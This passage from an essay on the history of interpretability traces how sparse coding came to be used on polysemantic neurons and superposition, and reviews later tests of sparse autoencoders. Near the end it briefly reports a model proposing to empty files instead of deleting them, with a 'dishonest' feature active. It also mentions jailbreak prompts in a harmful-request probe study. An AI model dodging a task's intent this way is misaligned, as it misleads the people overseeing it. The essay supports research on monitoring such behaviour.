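The more interesting factors appeared in later layers. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in parentheses, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". Yun and colleagues found that none of its 200 strongest activations at layer 4 or layer 6 fitted this pattern, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% did at layer 10. Another factor responded to many kinds of misfortune, including a broken foot, an outbreak of typhus and a house fire. A probe would have found these factors only if a researcher had thought to test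 for them.

They also tested one factor by editing its input. Factor 35 responded to runs of adjectives, and its strength was 9.5 on an album review that called the songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". It fell only to 9.2 with other positive adjectives, to 8.2 with negative ones, and to 7.8 when they deleted three of the adjectives. It was 0 on an unrelated sentence that also contained a quotation mark. This is better evidence than a list of examples because it shows which changes to the text affect the factor's strength.

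At the most abstract level, one factor responded to repetitive text on any subject, and another to the opening of a biography. The evidence here is mainly examples, with colours marking the words that mattered most to each activation.

Most of this evidence concerns the inputs on which a factor is strongest. A factor whose strongest examples share one meaning could still respond weakly to unrelated things, which matters to anyone trying to avoid polysemantic units. The selection of factors is another weakness. In the version they presented at a workshop in June 2021, Yun and colleagues acknowledged the danger of cherry-picking and pointed readers to a website with other factors. They also weakened a claim about the factors for single words. They had earlier written that all the strongest examples in a table had a single sense. In the June version they changed "all" to "nearly all" and noted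 that a factor for "light" as something that makes objects visible had also responded to a "light brown" Volkswagen.

### Was the dictionary overcomplete?

Later researchers in mechanistic interpretability knew the BERT paper but distinguished its method from their own. Bricken and colleagues described its dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer elements than the activations had dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) uses the slightly weaker term "non-overcomplete". If either description is right, the experiment could not have found more features than dimensions, and finding them is the main reason to use sparse coding against superposition.

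Yet Yun and colleagues wrote that there are typically more factors than dimensions, "so that the representation is *overcomplete*". Their appendix on training gives the number of dimensions, the penalty, the batch size and the number of steps, but not the number of factors. The examples include a factor numbered 386, so there were at least a few hundred, but an overcomplete dictionary would need more than 768, so the numbering is consistent with either account. The appendix therefore neither confirms nor refutes what later researchers wrote, though they may have known the size from the code or from the people who ran it.

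For a retrodiction test, the written description matters more than the number used in the run, because a language model learns from text. Yun and colleagues recommended an overcomplete dictionary in their text. A model that suggested learning more directions than neurons, with a few non-negative strengths for each activation vector, would have met the definition of the target by repeating what they had written. It could also have suggested looking at the inputs that activate each direction most, which was in the paper too.

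Yun and colleagues mentioned overcompleteness in passing, as a usual property of sparse coding, but did not argue that BERT represents more features than it has dimensions. A language model could have copied this part of the method without identifying why it would matter for polysemantic neurons.

### The other literature

Olah and colleagues had published that explanation in *Zoom In* a year before the BERT paper. Besides neuron 4e:55, they described a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars cleanly. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image, later layers can still distinguish the two.

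Olah and colleagues expressed two of the three premises that lead to sparse coding through an example about dogs and cars, without an equation. If the network is saving neurons, it has more features than neurons, and if sharing neurons depends on features rarely occurring together, the features are sparse. The third premise, that features are directions whose contributions add up, was already familiar from word embeddings.

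The "unfolded" network that Olah and colleagues hoped for would presumably need more units than the original, with few of them active on any given input. A sparse code has the same form, so "unfolding" nearly describes the output of sparse coding, but it doesn't include a procedure for producing that output. Their other suggestions lead away from sparse coding.

The two literatures also had people in common. Goh used a sparse dictionary on networks' internal vectors in 2016 and later co-wrote *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues thanked Olshausen for comments and support, and a year later he co-wrote the BERT paper. By March 2020, then, some people knew about both polysemantic neurons and sparse dictionaries, if that was all the connection needed.

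Some of these researchers may have thought of sparse coding and left it out of their papers. A reference list is weak evidence of what people know. The BERT paper, for example, cites neither of Olshausen and Field's papers on sparse coding, although Olshausen co-wrote it. Researchers also leave out ideas that they haven't tried yet or that failed when they tried them.

### Which links were in print

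The table compares the three papers that come closest to making the connection.

| | Connection to Olshausen and Field | Use of "superposition" | Discusses polysemantic neurons? | Proposes a sparse dictionary for hidden activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Cites their 1997 paper | Senses within a word's embedding | No | No, for word embeddings |
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Thanks Olshausen | Features spread over neurons that have other roles | Yes | No |
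| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Olshausen is an author, but no citation | Factors within an activation vector | No | Yes |

No paper has a "yes" in both of the two columns on the right, which is the important gap. Arora and colleagues wrote about polysemy, but only the polysemy of words.

The papers in the column on superposition use the word in two senses, so they agree less than the column suggests. For Arora, Yun and their colleagues, as for Olshausen and Field in 1996, a superposition is a weighted sum, which could have fewer terms than there are dimensions. Olah and colleagues use the word for a network storing a feature in neurons it already uses for something else, because it has too few neurons. Sparse coding connects the two meanings because it recovers the terms of a sum even when there are more possible terms than dimensions, but someone would have had to notice this connection.

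Yun and colleagues came very close to noticing the connection between sparse coding and polysemantic neurons. They considered examining BERT's dimensions one at a time, but reported that these are "not semantically meaningful" and used learned factors instead. Solving polysemantic neurons with sparse coding requires the same step, from unreadable units to a learned dictionary. The main difference is that they treated the unreadable dimensions as an obstacle and did not ask whether each one mixed several features.

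They also suggested using dictionary learning on image networks with connections like BERT's, which add each layer's input to its output. InceptionV1 lacks these connections, so the argument for sharing one dictionary across layers would not apply to it, but one could still learn a separate dictionary for each layer.

A model would therefore have had to take only a small step and recognise that a dimension with no clear meaning in BERT and a neuron that responds to cats and cars in InceptionV1 might be examples of the same problem. The two bodies of research overlapped in people and vocabulary, unlike those on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, which Don Swanson connected. Unless the cutoff were moved to before March 2021, a correct answer would be little evidence that the model could have transferred sparse coding to hidden activations on its own, because someone had already done so in print.

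A model might still not have found the answer easily. The BERT paper appeared at a workshop and was one of a great many on interpreting BERT, although Synced (2021), an AI news site, covered it that April. Language models tend to recall what appears often in their training data, which would have contained far more about probing and principal component analysis than about transformer factors.

The wording of the question could matter as much as the amount of text. A prompt about polysemantic neurons uses the vocabulary of *Zoom In*, so a model that retrieved papers by association would probably retrieve that one first. *Zoom In* gives an excellent account of the problem, but its remedies don't include sparse coding. If the prompt also mentioned superposition, the model could instead retrieve the BERT paper, which has that word in its subtitle.

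## How the link was made in 2022 and 2023

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, connected the two bodies of research in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They made superposition testable and named sparse coding as a way to undo it. By October 2023, two groups had used sparse coding to extract readable features from language models.

### Stating the problem

*Zoom In* had described superposition in words. Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to show when it happens. The simplest takes a list x of feature strengths, most of them zero, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to restore the original:

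h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The experimenters choose the features, so, unlike in a real network, they know exactly what h contains.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also applied ReLU to the hidden layer h, so that its individual entries could be studied as neurons. In a network with ten features and five neurons, every neuron represented a single feature when each feature was present in at least half of the inputs. When each feature was present in only 5% to 8% of inputs, the network represented eight features, and all five neurons were polysemantic. In a larger network trained to compute absolute values, with 100 features and 40 neurons, the neurons also became more polysemantic as features became rarer.

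These experiments tie polysemantic neurons to rare features that outnumber the neurons, an explanation missing from a report that a neuron responds to both cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which detect more specific things that presumably turn up less often.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues count any method that can list all of a network's features as a solution to superposition. One option is to train a network that has no superposition, so that a list of its neurons is a list of its features. Another is to train the network as usual and look for an overcomplete set of directions afterwards. A third is to combine the two, by reducing superposition a little and then decoding what remains. They argue that a small reduction should barely affect performance, because training would have continued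 if slightly more or less superposition made a real difference.

They describe the search for directions as "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem" and give the matrix equation in a footnote, but say little else about the method. Most of the passage explains why the search would be hard. The number of features is unknown, and the features are not parts of the network's visible structure, which makes it harder to follow what the network does with them. The calculation could also be enormous. For a large language model, they imagine a table of activations for millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and a dictionary that might need a thousand times as many elements as there are neurons.

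Elhage and colleagues do not seem to have favoured sparse coding. They gave more space to networks without superposition, and they thought that, in practical terms, the most important open question was how to control whether superposition occurs. Some early follow-up work took the same direction. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues later published with the paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported that they had removed polysemantic neurons from toy networks by changing how they built and trained the networks. In some cases this did not seem to reduce performance.

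### What the authors added later

The paper's web page has changed since 2022, which matters for dating the idea. Elhage and colleagues now call sparse coding "probably the most natural mathematical formulation" of the search for feature directions, but that sentence is missing from the text of 21 September 2022, a week after publication. The section containing it also discusses results from December 2022, so its current version must be later than that. Their remark that neuroscientists use sparse coding the other way round comes from the same section.

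The revision also changed the credits. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues traced the idea of superposition to work on polysemantic neurons and separately mentioned a 2019 paper about storing several whole networks in one set of weights. The revised page gives the earliest credit to Arora and colleagues' work on word senses, followed by Gabriel Goh's essay. It also thanks Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work that Elhage and colleagues had missed.

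The September paper's reference list includes Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on overcomplete dictionaries, although the passage on sparse coding doesn't cite it. The list omits Arora and colleagues, Goh's essay and the BERT paper. The omission of the BERT paper is striking because Elhage and colleagues knew related researchers' work. They cited a 2019 paper on storing several networks, with "superposition" in its title, by Brian Cheung, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and others. All three also published on sparse dictionaries for word embeddings that year. Elhage and colleagues did not cite the papers by these researchers that had already tried the method they were proposing.

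They probably got to sparse coding from the general form of the problem, not from its earlier applications to networks. This isn't certain, because Goh, who had used a sparse dictionary himself, gave them detailed feedback. But if it's right, they recognised that an old method fitted a new problem, without using the papers that would have let them simply recall the answer. A retrodiction test is meant to show whether a model can do the same.

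### A simple method on synthetic data

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture took up the proposal and published an interim report in December 2022. They wanted to know whether sparse coding would find the true features. Nobody can check this on a real network, so they started with synthetic data.

They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and treated these as the true features. Each data point was a sum of a few features, each with a random strength. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and some more likely to appear together.

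They then trained a sparse autoencoder. It resembled the one that Chang and colleagues had used on word embeddings, but with ReLU and an L1 penalty on the strengths a that it computes for each data point x:

a = ReLU(Mx + b)

x′ = Da

The autoencoder learns M, b and D during training, and the columns of D are the learned features. It expands a few numbers into many features and then compresses them again. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues does this in the opposite order, first compressing many features into a few numbers and then expanding them.

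To score the result, the Conjecture researchers took each true feature, found the learned direction closest to it, and averaged the similarities. They called this the mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

Here the f's are the *n* true features and the d's are the learned ones. A score of 1 means the dictionary contains every true feature exactly.

The example of three features in two neurons shows why they needed such a score. Rotating all three dictionary elements by 30 degrees leaves the reconstruction perfect, but each true feature is then 30 degrees from the nearest element, so the score falls from 1 to 0.87. Chance adds little to the score in a space as large as theirs, where 512 random directions would score only about 0.2. But the score ignores any element that isn't the best match for some feature, so a dictionary could contain duplicates or meaningless extras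 and still score 1.

The autoencoder recovered the true features almost perfectly when the penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Recovery was only slightly worse when the dictionary had up to eight times as many elements as there were features. This tolerance is helpful because nobody knows the right number of elements for a real network.

The researchers had divided the penalty by the number of dictionary elements, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each active feature. This is probably why larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties. A reader guessed from the plots that they had done this, and Sharkey later called the choice "pretty silly".

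The Conjecture researchers reported "slight surprise" that so simple a method worked. They had thought that an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well but learn the wrong directions, and a couple of other researchers they spoke to were also unsure. Yet they could point to a proof, in a textbook by Wright and Ma, that L1 minimisation can recover sparse combinations of known features. Even people who already saw the problem as sparse coding, and who cited Olshausen and Field, did not expect the simplest version to succeed. A language model that proposed the method but doubted it would work would have shared these researchers' doubts.

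### An inconclusive first try

The Conjecture researchers next applied the autoencoder to a six-layer language model that they had trained on Wikipedia. They had no true features to compare with, so they needed other signs that a dictionary was the right size, and they had found three on the synthetic data. Units that never activated began to appear when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. Both parts of the training loss levelled off around the best penalty. Dictionaries of different sizes contained similar features if they were all large enough, since there is only one correct set of features to find.

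None of these signs was conclusive for the language model. In the layer the researchers took as representative, even the largest dictionary had no inactive units, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. The researchers thought the dictionaries might be too small or need more training, the data might be noisy, or the network might have no fixed set of true features to find. In the comments below the report, readers objected that the synthetic data had been too easy, with only twice as many features as dimensions. Sharkey agreed that real networks probably pack their features much more tightly.

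Within three months of the proposal, the researchers had tried it and tentatively estimated that the model, whose internal vectors had 256 dimensions, represented more than 100,000 features. If that was right, extracting the features of the largest models could cost more than training them. The researchers still expected to make progress, but wrote that building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive".

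Sharkey later regretted giving the figure of 100,000 because he felt that people had read too much into it. He also strongly suspected that the language-model autoencoders had needed more training. He later estimated that the report had sped up research on superposition by between 0.1 months (about three days) and 4 months. People are poor judges of their own influence, but this estimate is modest, and it implies that he thought others would soon have reached similar results without him.

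An Anthropic researcher commented below the Conjecture report that Anthropic's team had been working on "very similar things" and had also been training autoencoders to find sparse codes for activations.

### Why Anthropic chose the autoencoder

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that Anthropic had explored all three options since *Toy Models of Superposition*. The option that had received the most attention in 2022 failed.

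Bricken and colleagues could remove superposition, but some neurons stayed polysemantic. This happened even in the extreme case where they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which leaves no room for superposition. The neurons stayed polysemantic because mixing features lowers the loss, as in their example of four features and a single neuron. In 2022 the question had been how much performance a network would lose without superposition. By 2023 Bricken and colleagues had concluded that this approach couldn't produce fully monosemantic language models, however much performance they gave up.

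The toy networks may have made the approach look better than it was. Elhage and colleagues had trained them to minimise squared error, which may give a polysemantic neuron no advantage over one that represents a single feature. Language models are instead trained to assign high probability to the correct next word.

Bricken and colleagues tried several established dictionary learning algorithms and reported "significant issues with overfitting", which generally means that a method fits quirks of its training data and does worse on new data. They also worried that these algorithms might be too powerful. Finding the sparsest code exactly takes too much computation for a network to do it from one layer to the next, so an algorithm that searches thoroughly might find features that the network itself can't recover. A sparse autoencoder works much like a layer of the network, so it should find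 roughly what a layer could find. It can also handle far more data.

Sparse coding was the right kind of method, but Anthropic didn't end up using its best-developed algorithms. Someone who had recommended one of those algorithms in 2021 would have had the right idea but might still have got disappointing results.

Bricken and colleagues describe their autoencoder as similar to the one from Sharkey's group at Conjecture. They mention interim reports by researchers who investigated the approach independently in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. The comment below Conjecture's report suggests that Anthropic and Conjecture arrived at the idea separately, and Bricken and colleagues don't say that Anthropic took it from Conjecture.

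### Readable features in two language models

Sharkey also supervised the project that became *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released in September 2023. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of small, openly available language models. To measure how interpretable a feature was, they had another language model write an explanation of it and checked how well the explanation predicted when the feature would be active. The learned features scored higher than directions found by other methods, including principal component analysis and independent component analysis.

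Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's output. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The learned features let them locate what was responsible for the model's answer more precisely than earlier ways of breaking up the activations did.

Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, in some sense the simplest language model they did not understand. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, 200 times as many as Yun and colleagues used for BERT. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 elements, and most of the detailed analysis concerns one with 4,096.

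Bricken and colleagues judged subjectively that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret, which fits Sharkey's suspicion that his autoencoders had needed more training. Some units stopped activating during training, so the team periodically reset them to match data points that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This produced more usable features.

"Towards Monosemanticity" argues that several features have specific causal effects in the model and correspond to no single neuron. It also argues that the typical feature is interpretable and that the features account for a meaningful share of what the studied layer does. The team looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them. Researchers have since disputed how much the features explain, but in 2023 these results were enough to make the sparse autoencoder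 a standard tool.

### From the Redwood Center to Anthropic

Trenton Bricken knew both fields. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, that he had entered graduate school to apply machine learning to protein design but drifted into computational neuroscience, though he had "no business there at all". One of his early papers related attention, the mechanism that transformers use to move information between words, to a model of memory from the 1980s. Another found that networks can develop sparse representations when they train on noisy inputs.

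Bricken began working with Olshausen at the Redwood Center in Berkeley in September 2022, the month *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. He joined Anthropic in January 2023.

He was in contact with the people working on the problem before then. The Conjecture researchers thanked him for comments on their report and tested whether his finding about noise could improve their method. Autoencoders trained on noisy data also recovered the true features, but slightly less accurately and within a narrower range of settings.

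The dates don't support the idea that Bricken brought sparse coding from Olshausen's laboratory to Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues had already named the method in the month he arrived at Berkeley. The Anthropic researcher's comment also seems to date from soon after the Conjecture report. If so, the team was training autoencoders before Bricken joined.

Bricken doesn't claim to have brought the idea either. He told Patel that he joined a team of five with "so many ideas floating around", and that his main contribution was carrying them out through quick, careful experiments. He also credited luck. His account is consistent with the dates, although people often play down their part in a success.

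### Was stating the problem the hard part?

On one reading, the method followed almost immediately once somebody stated the problem precisely. Elhage and colleagues needed only a sentence and a footnote to name the method, apparently without relying on any earlier application to networks. About three months later, Conjecture and Anthropic both seem to have been training sparse autoencoders. The interval may be a little longer, because drafts circulated before publication. Sid Black, for instance, gave feedback on both *Toy Models of Superposition* and the Conjecture report.

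If this reading is right, a language model's chances depend heavily on how much of that statement the prompt supplies. But the precise statement and the method appeared in the same paper, so we don't know which the authors thought of first. Their toy network compresses a sparse list of numbers and then recovers it, which is very close to the standard problem in compressed sensing. They also discussed their results with specialists, including Piotr Indyk, who had helped prove the limit on sparse recovery. They may have had sparse recovery in mind when they designed the network. If so, they took their statement of the problem from a field that already had methods for solving it, and the statement itself linked the two fields.

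### Did it take people from both fields?

The link may instead not have been obvious. *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, 30 months before *Toy Models of Superposition*. Nobody proposed sparse coding in print during that time, which is odd if it was such a natural response. Perhaps making the link required people who knew both interpretability and sparse coding.

People who knew both fields had been involved from the start, since Goh co-wrote *Zoom In* and Olshausen commented on it. Knowing both fields was evidently not enough to produce a published proposal. It is less clear whether that knowledge was necessary. The Conjecture researchers applied the method without any obvious background in neuroscience, but they had learned from a paper which literature to look up.

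The delay is also a poor measure of how hard the link was to make, because very few people were working on the problem. Anthropic's interpretability team still had only five members when Bricken joined. The few people working on the problem may also have preferred to train cleaner networks, as they still seem to have in 2022.

A language model in a retrodiction test would have read widely in both fields, as Goh presumably had. But an examiner would ask it directly for a way to find the features, whereas a researcher has to decide that the question is worth pursuing. Researchers probably spent some of those 30 months on that decision, which the model would not have to make.

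The first reading fits the evidence better, though it needs amending. The difficult step was to describe polysemantic neurons as a sparse recovery problem, which required some knowledge of another field but probably not a career in it.

### One case, told in hindsight

This episode shows that people could propose sparse coding for superposition using ideas that were almost all in print by the end of 2021. The toy experiments were new, but they used small networks and artificial data, so somebody could have run them years earlier.

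We can't tell from this episode how likely the proposal was, because nobody knows how many people thought about polysemantic neurons between 2020 and 2022 and either came up with something else or came up with sparse coding and dropped it. There is also a selection effect, because the episode attracts attention only because sparse autoencoders became popular. If Anthropic had succeeded in training networks without polysemantic neurons, people would now remember *Toy Models of Superposition* for that suggestion and pay little attention to its passage on sparse coding.

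Even the main document has been edited with hindsight. The current web page suggests more confidence in sparse coding, and more familiarity with its history, than the original text of September 2022. The original lists sparse coding second among three suggestions and then immediately gives reasons why it might be impractical. A language model that gave the same answer, with the same doubts, would have done as well as the people who made the link.

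## Experiments since 2023 on whether the method works

Sparse coding is the target of this retrodiction test because researchers adopted it, which doesn't prove it was the right choice. If the method had failed completely, a model that suggested something else might have shown better judgement than the researchers. In experiments since 2023, sparse autoencoders have found useful structure in very large models, but it is doubtful that they recover the features a network actually uses, and simpler methods often do at least as well on practical tasks.

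### Results on large models

In 2023 the main worry was that the method would work only on small models. Eight months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2024) reported extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and several open models.

Anthropic was still using the method in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" for studying behaviour that matters for safety. The company's researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look at which features were active. They can then search other transcripts for the same features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party guide to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes one example. As the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, a feature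 labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active on words such as "dishonest".

The autoencoder learned this feature without anyone specifying it in advance, which is the method's main attraction. But the label only summarises the text that activates the feature. It doesn't show that the model felt guilty or that the feature affected the model's behaviour.

### Random networks

If sparse autoencoders reveal what a network has learned, they should find much less in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same average and spread.

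They then sampled 100 units from each autoencoder and scored how well a language model's explanation of each unit identified the words that activated it, a method similar to Cunningham and colleagues'. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a fresh random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests why random networks can look interpretable. Any particular word is rare, so text is already sparse before a network processes it, and a random network may largely preserve that sparsity. An autoencoder can then learn a unit that responds to a single word, and such a unit is easy to explain.

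In the trained networks, though, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should. In the random networks, they still mostly responded to one token or a few. The autoencoders had therefore found something extra in the trained networks that the explanation scores didn't reflect.

Other comparisons are more favourable to the method. Bricken and colleagues found that the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap between trained and random models, but it narrowed as the models grew, which is discouraging for a method that people want to use on large ones.

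Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail. An autoencoder that finds word-level structure in a random network may be describing that network correctly. They titled an earlier version of their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and in the new title they blame the metrics.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They began with synthetic data, as the Conjecture researchers had in 2022, but used 32 features per dimension instead of two. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They tested four recent autoencoder designs and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

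When all features were equally common, three designs explained about two thirds of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest units for each input and sets the rest to zero. It recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

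This is a severe test because compressed sensing roughly requires k log(n/k) dimensions, which here is 20 × ln 160, or about 101, and the data had 100. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the directions could be learned, and the limit doesn't explain the other three designs' poor results.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and dictionaries of 73,728 elements. One baseline fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained everything else. A looser version let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point.

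The looser version did almost as well as a fully trained autoencoder. Its explanations scored 0.88, against 0.90, and in another design it explained 79% of the variance, against 85%. It matched the trained autoencoder on a test of editing facts, which measures, for example, whether changing a few units can make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

However, the looser baseline could have learned a good deal by turning its directions 37 degrees. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with a given feature. A 37-degree turn can raise that to more than 0.6.

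With the directions completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. But these autoencoders could match fully trained ones, with a score of 0.70, when the single best unit was used to predict a property of the text, such as its topic. With so many random directions, some are likely to match a topic by luck. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on this prediction test than on the editing test.

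Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the standard set of benchmarks, supports that critique. Chanin found two tests on which scores could fall as an autoencoder trained for longer. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish similar designs, and four of those seven concerned reconstruction. Poor benchmarks weaken the evidence from both the negative results and the positive results that made the method popular.

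The method also has a consistency problem that doesn't depend on benchmarks. If a network has one true set of features, separate training runs should find the same set. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders trained on identical data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity in sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to remove it. Researchers are developing training methods that give more consistent results. Inconsistency also matters less to someone who wants leads to investigate than to someone who wants a complete list of a network's features.

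### Comparison with known features

Researchers can also test the method on a task where they already know which features matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using GPT-2 Small and sentences like Cunningham and colleagues' example about Mary and John. Earlier work had shown that the network tracks the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

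Makelov and colleagues calculated a direction for each of these directly from labelled examples. The direction for "Mary" as the answer, for instance, is

average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences.

To change the model's answer from Mary to John, researchers subtracted Mary's direction and added John's. They then compared the model's prediction with the one it made when they inserted the activations from a real sentence about John. The two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time for edits like this.

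In the 2024 version of the paper, sparse autoencoders found interpretable features but gave less control than these supervised directions. They also tended to miss features. For example, at one point in the network that represented both names, they learned units for the name with the slightly stronger signal and few for the other.

The conference version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), is more favourable because it includes newer designs. The original design, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, was still clearly worse than the supervised directions, but TopK was competitive with them.

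Makelov and colleagues helped TopK by training it on sentences from this one task and allowing three active units, the number of attributes they already knew about. Autoencoders of the original design did even worse when trained on general text, which is how people usually train them.

Freezing the dictionary at random directions also made control much worse, so learning the directions helped here. Yet in the 2024 version, autoencoders trained on task data with frozen directions did about as well as autoencoders fully trained on general text alone. Sparse autoencoders may need training data that suits the question, which is a problem for researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for.

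### Detecting harmful requests

The main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were once to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study the basic science behind them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team announced that they were giving this research lower priority, partly because of an experiment on detecting harmful requests.

The researchers trained classifiers on a chat model's activations to recognise requests with harmful intent, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A classifier that used a single autoencoder unit couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 units fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about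 half the gap.

The autoencoder did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which they then removed. But they thought they could probably have found the differences without it.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claims for sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a classifier that works better on new data. He thought autoencoders were more promising when nobody has labelled data for the concept. For example, he and his colleagues had used autoencoder units to remove gender information from a classifier that predicted people's professions, without examples that separated gender from profession. He conceded that deleting gendered words had since worked well on that task too.

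Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that the decision rested on several disappointing results, not just this one. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that adding autoencoder-based classifiers to standard ones did not consistently improve results. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare against.

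Marks and the DeepMind team disagreed less than they appear to in this exchange. Marks was happy to treat sparse autoencoders as a kind of clustering, and Smith and colleagues still expected them to help explore unexplained behaviour. In taking these positions, both sides gave up the hope of a complete and accurate list of features, which had attracted Elhage and colleagues in 2022.

### Words in context

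Some critics question the method's assumption that the features at each token are independent of those at every other token. A sparse autoencoder makes this assumption implicitly by adding up a separate sparsity penalty for each token. Each penalty reflects how likely the feature weights at that token are, so adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities, which gives the joint probability only if the features are independent across tokens.

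Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. They also found that activations became more complex as a text went on, whereas a standard autoencoder is built on the assumption that the number of active features stays about the same throughout.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into a part that is predictable from the preceding text and a sparse part that represents new information. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard autoencoders but organised the information differently. Lubana and colleagues separated the slow and fast changes in the activations and measured how similar each was to the learned codes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow changes and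 0.54 for the fast ones, while the predictable part of Temporal Feature Analysis scored 0.75 for the slow changes.

The difference shows up in sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Standard autoencoders grouped the words according to the misleading reading, while the predictable part of the new method grouped them correctly. The evidence comes from small sets of artificial sentences and stories. Lubana and colleagues still use a sparse code for the new information, so they are proposing to add to sparse coding rather than abandon it.

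Anthropic has run into a related difficulty. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In a preliminary experiment from June 2026, Anthropic averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. A language model judged the resulting features the better description of the turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features. Anthropic is also developing a tool that turns activations directly into text. Its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), noted that the outputs of sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves".

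### The historical answer and the correct answer

A retrodiction test could measure whether a model can predict what researchers went on to do, or whether it can propose a method that works. Researchers went on to use sparse dictionary learning, but a different method may solve the problem better, and which is best is still in dispute. The prompt in this test is a request for a way to find the features, but the target answer is the method researchers used.

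A model could give good advice without proposing sparse coding. A linear probe seems to be the better choice for detecting something known in advance, such as harmful intent, and probes were common before 2022. But a probe needs labels, so it would be an incomplete answer to this prompt. Other alternatives deserve less credit. For example, training networks without superposition was a reasonable idea in 2021 but later failed.

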